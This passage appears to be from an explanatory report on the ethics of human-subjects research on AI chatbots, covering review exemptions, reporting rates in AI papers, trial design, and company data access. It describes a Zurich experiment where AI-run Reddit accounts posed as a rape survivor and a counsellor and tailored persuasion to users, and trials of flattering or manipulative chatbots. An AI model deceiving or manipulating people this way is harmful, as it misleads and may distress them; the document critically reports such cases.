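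The exemption for harmless tasks covers only brief ones. In recommendations that HHS (2017) published, an advisory committee interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. It gave the example of playing background music every night in nursing-home rooms, which is harmless but goes on too long to qualify. By that standard, Liu and colleagues' 15-minute experiment on fractions might be exempt, but a 28-day chatbot trial could not be, even if it were harmless. The exemption also excludes children, and surveys and interviews of children generally need review too. Studies of slow harms and studies of teenagers are therefore among the least likely to be exempt.

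When a study does need approval, the committee checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, will choose participants fairly, will obtain consent and will protect privacy. The risks must also be reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under HHS's rule, however, the committee should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. For example, a trial that identifies the most persuasive way to argue with voters could help propagandists, but the committee should not count that as a risk of the study. Somebody else, such as the funder or the researchers, has to consider that danger.

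Committees may also be poorly prepared for AI research. OHRP, the HHS office that oversees human-subjects protections, describes a workshop in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). A university research-integrity director said there that many AI projects do not readily fit the definition of human-subjects research and that many of the rest may be exempt. Another speaker worried about adding work for committees that are already overburdened. Confusion about the rules is not limited to AI researchers. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) lists "When is IRB approval required?" as a common question in the emails the office received between 2020 and 2024. Improvements may be slow. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that the office's director lost her job in July 2025, after six months in which she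 had begun arranging a study of whether parts of the Common Rule work.

### Researchers without a committee

The Common Rule applies to research that the federal government conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Nearly all American universities apply it to all their human studies anyway, according to McKee, but a company or non-profit that pays for its own research usually doesn't have to. (Separate rules cover trials of medical products.)

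Several of Bo and colleagues' interviewees from companies and non-profits said the lack of formal ethics review held them back, particularly from high-risk studies. It can also limit where they publish. Springer, a large academic publisher, requires papers on human subjects to state that an ethics committee approved the study or granted an exemption.

A small organisation may not need its own committee, because the Common Rule lets an institution rely on another organisation's. Some larger companies have created their own. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, mentions the company's review committee, founded in 2019, and an ethics programme that Microsoft Research started in 2013. Such bodies probably understand the technology better than most university committees, but they are less independent if their members work for the company whose product is under study. The Common Rule bars members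 with a conflicting interest from reviewing a project, but companies not covered by the rule can choose whether to do the same.

Companies sometimes argue that they don't need ethics review because they are testing a product, not seeking general knowledge. This is reasonable for a test of where to put a button. McKee objects that many AI companies claim a broader purpose, such as making AI safe for humanity. But a mission statement is weak evidence of any particular test's purpose, so it seems better to ask what the test was designed to find out. A company that tests whether a warm chatbot makes people lonely is trying to learn something about people, even if it also uses the answer to improve its product.

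### How often AI papers report review

McKee used a language model to check 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI (2021–2023) and NeurIPS (2021–2022), and identified 838 (8.8%) that involved collecting new data from people, including annotators. The table shows how many of these papers reported each of three ethical practices.

| Conference | Independent ethics review | Consent | Payment |
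|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 9.9% | 2.6% | 19.5% |
| NeurIPS | 53.6% | 43.8% | 33.6% |
| Both | 25.8% | 17.5% | 24.6% |

These figures don't show that the other researchers skipped review or failed to obtain consent. Some may have obtained both without mentioning it in a short conference paper, some studies may have been exempt, and some participants may have been unpaid volunteers. The language model may also have made mistakes, which McKee spot-checked for.

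The type of work partly explains why few AI papers report ethics review. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, reviewed papers that used online workers and found that 10% of those at NeurIPS from 2018 to 2021 reported ethics review, compared with 72% of psychology papers from 2021. But most of the NeurIPS papers asked workers to evaluate a model's output, while 95% of the psychology papers studied the workers' own behaviour. Among papers that studied behaviour, 10 of 22 at NeurIPS (45%) reported review, about the same as at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction (47%). The share in psychology was still much higher, at 73%, and none of the nine such papers at ICLR, another leading AI conference, reported review.

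The two counts differ for NeurIPS. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that 19% of the relevant 2021 papers reported ethics review, far below McKee's 53.6% for 2021 and 2022 together. McKee included studies that didn't use online workers, and those studies may be more likely to go through a university committee. The language model could also have misread the checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2021, which includes a question about IRB approval.

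That checklist had a mixed effect. The share of papers reporting payment rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, but the share reporting ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. This is probably because anyone who hires online workers has a wage to report, while many authors could decide that ethics review didn't apply to them. ICLR's code of ethics, also from 2021, asks authors to assess and report the need for approval, yet only 3 of its 24 relevant papers in 2022 mentioned review. A conference that wants better reporting could require authors to name the committee that reviewed their study or explain why they didn't need review.

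Both counts end by early 2023, before most of the chatbot experiments described earlier, so reporting may have improved since then.

### Measuring a harm without causing it

To find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent, researchers may have to give it to people who then become dependent. A trial would be more useful if this harm were more likely, but it would also be harder to justify.

Consent doesn't fully solve this problem. Participants should know the risks, but people who have just read that a chatbot may flatter them will probably be more sceptical of its compliments. Researchers therefore use several methods to reduce the danger, but each makes the results less informative in some way.

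Written scenarios don't put anyone's friendships or health at risk, but people may react differently when the problem is their own. The imagined disputes used by Cheng and colleagues overstated how much flattery affects people in real ones. Other scenarios could understate the harm, since a made-up crisis is less upsetting than a real one.

Another option is to start with a small dose, such as five minutes of conversation a day. This is sensible, but researchers can't multiply the result to predict what three hours a day would do, because a harm might appear only after a certain amount of use. A stronger version of a chatbot also doesn't always have a stronger effect. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

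Researchers can also screen out people at high risk, such as those with a history of psychosis. Suppose 5% of a companion app's users are vulnerable and the app harms 10% of them, but only 0.1% of everyone else. The rate of harm among all users is then

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

A trial that excluded all the vulnerable users would find a rate of 0.1%, about a sixth of the real rate. The screening would protect participants, but the developer should not present the result as the risk to the public.

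Some studies have to mislead participants temporarily, for instance by hiding that a chatbot will give bad advice. McKee recommends avoiding deception where possible and otherwise debriefing participants (telling them the truth) as soon as data collection ends. Debriefing makes lasting effects hard to study, because once researchers correct a false belief, they can't measure how long it would have lasted. Debriefed participants may also warn future participants about the deception. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Milgram insisted that he had debriefed them all, but McKee cites archival research showing that he had not, partly to keep later participants from learning about the deception.

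Stopping rules limit the harm if a trial goes badly. Before the trial begins, the researchers decide what would make them end it, such as a certain rise in distress among people using the chatbot. They then have to check the data repeatedly, and five checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A stricter threshold at each check fixes this, but a trial that stops early still gives a less precise estimate and tends to exaggerate the effect.

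Participants must also be free to leave the study. If the people a chatbot upsets leave first, the study will make the chatbot look safer than it is. Researchers should therefore compare how many people leave each group and, where possible, ask those who leave why.

Observing people who already use a product does not increase their exposure to it, but it has the usual weaknesses of observational research. Researchers who read users' conversations also need a plan for what to do if someone appears to be in danger. Asking existing users to stop for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did, measures the effect of giving up a chatbot, which may differ from the effect of starting to use one. The most dependent users may also refuse to take part. Simulated users avoid the danger to people, but they are poor evidence of what happens to real users.

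Randomising a safeguard may often be the best option. A company could give half of its willing adult users a version that encourages them to take breaks and leave the other half with the product they already use. Nobody would face more risk than before, and the trial could include heavy users, whom most experiments miss. It would show whether the safeguard helps, but not how much harm the original product does compared with no chatbot. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to run the trial.

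### Two experiments without consent

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some saw fewer cheerful posts and others saw fewer gloomy ones, and their own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction as their feeds. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results in 2014 and argued that users had consented by accepting a data policy that listed research among the company's internal uses of their information. According to McKee, critics replied that academic standards require researchers to explain a study clearly to participants.

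Cornell's ethics committee had decided that the project did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The work therefore appeared in a scientific journal without the review a university experiment would normally have had. After the criticism, the journal published an expression of concern and Facebook introduced an internal review process for sensitive research. But the revised Common Rule still generally exempts companies that pay for their own research. Two of Bo and colleagues' interviewees still mentioned the Facebook study as an example of an ethical failure.

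The second case involved AI directly. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Some comments were tailored to guesses about the other user's age, gender and politics. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and its users learned about the experiment only in April 2025, when the moderators announced it.

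The researchers said the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. This is plausible, since people who know that an account may be a machine could argue differently. But it would not be enough to waive consent under the US rule, which did not apply in Zurich. The Congressional Research Service explains that a study must also pose no more than minimal risk, and that the waiver must not harm the participants' rights or welfare. An account posing as a rape survivor could easily distress someone who had been raped. Covert research was more realistic, but it was not the only way to study AI persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of consenting adults argue with persuasive chatbots.

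Zurich's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university said that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Both cases involved a university with an ethics committee, but Cornell's did not review the project and Zurich's could only advise.

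### What companies know about their users

AI companies hold their users' conversations, keep old versions of their models, and can give different versions to randomly chosen users. Outsiders usually have much less access. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab could analyse millions of ChatGPT conversations, while Moore and colleagues had the logs of only 19 people. People who donate their logs may also differ from those who don't. Outsiders can experiment on models that anyone can download, as Kirk and colleagues did, but this doesn't give them access to millions of existing users.

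Companies that study their own products have a conflict of interest. A policy manager told Bo and colleagues that companies have a business incentive to make their models seem robust, and that people trust their results too readily because they employ the best scientists. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering findings. For example, Anthropic helped show that some of its users' conversations carried a severe risk of distorting their view of reality. Such papers suggest that company research has some value, but outsiders can't tell what a company chose not to publish. It would help if companies publicly registered every large user trial before starting it, because people could then ask about results that never appeared.

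The imbalance also affects participants. McKee points out that companies may ask people to sign confidentiality agreements before they try a new model. Even if an agreement lets them report harm, the legal language may frighten them into keeping quiet.

Independent researchers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action when they test AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven major developers and found that none fully protected outsiders who test their systems in good faith. Their terms of service often prohibited such tests. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith research. A safe harbor could help with some human studies, for example if a team needs to make a commercial chatbot behave manipulatively in a supervised experiment. But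 it would mainly protect model testing, and it would not give anyone access to records of real use.

Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Both arrangements make evaluation more independent, though a long delay could make a finding about a current model much less useful. They will help research on users only if they cover users' conversations and the results of internal trials, because an evaluator can't tell from inspecting a model and its safeguards whether people became lonelier after using it.

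European law comes closer to giving researchers data on people. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. This could help researchers study AI-generated content that spreads through social media. This access covers private conversations with a chatbot only if the chatbot's service falls under the same rules, and researchers would still have to justify access to such sensitive material.

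Privacy is a legitimate reason for companies to be cautious about sharing data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, so removing their names may not hide who they are. A psychiatrist who chairs an ethics committee warned at OHRP's workshop that AI can identify people by combining datasets that seem unconnected. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, but better technology could make a dataset identifiable after a company has shared it.

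Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could act as neutral intermediaries, giving academics access to company data under independent ethics oversight. One way to do this would be to keep the conversations on the company's computers. Outside researchers would submit their analysis, and the intermediary would run it and release only totals for large groups. To check for classifier errors, the company could ask a random sample of users to let approved researchers read their conversations, and the researchers could compare their own judgements with the classifier's.
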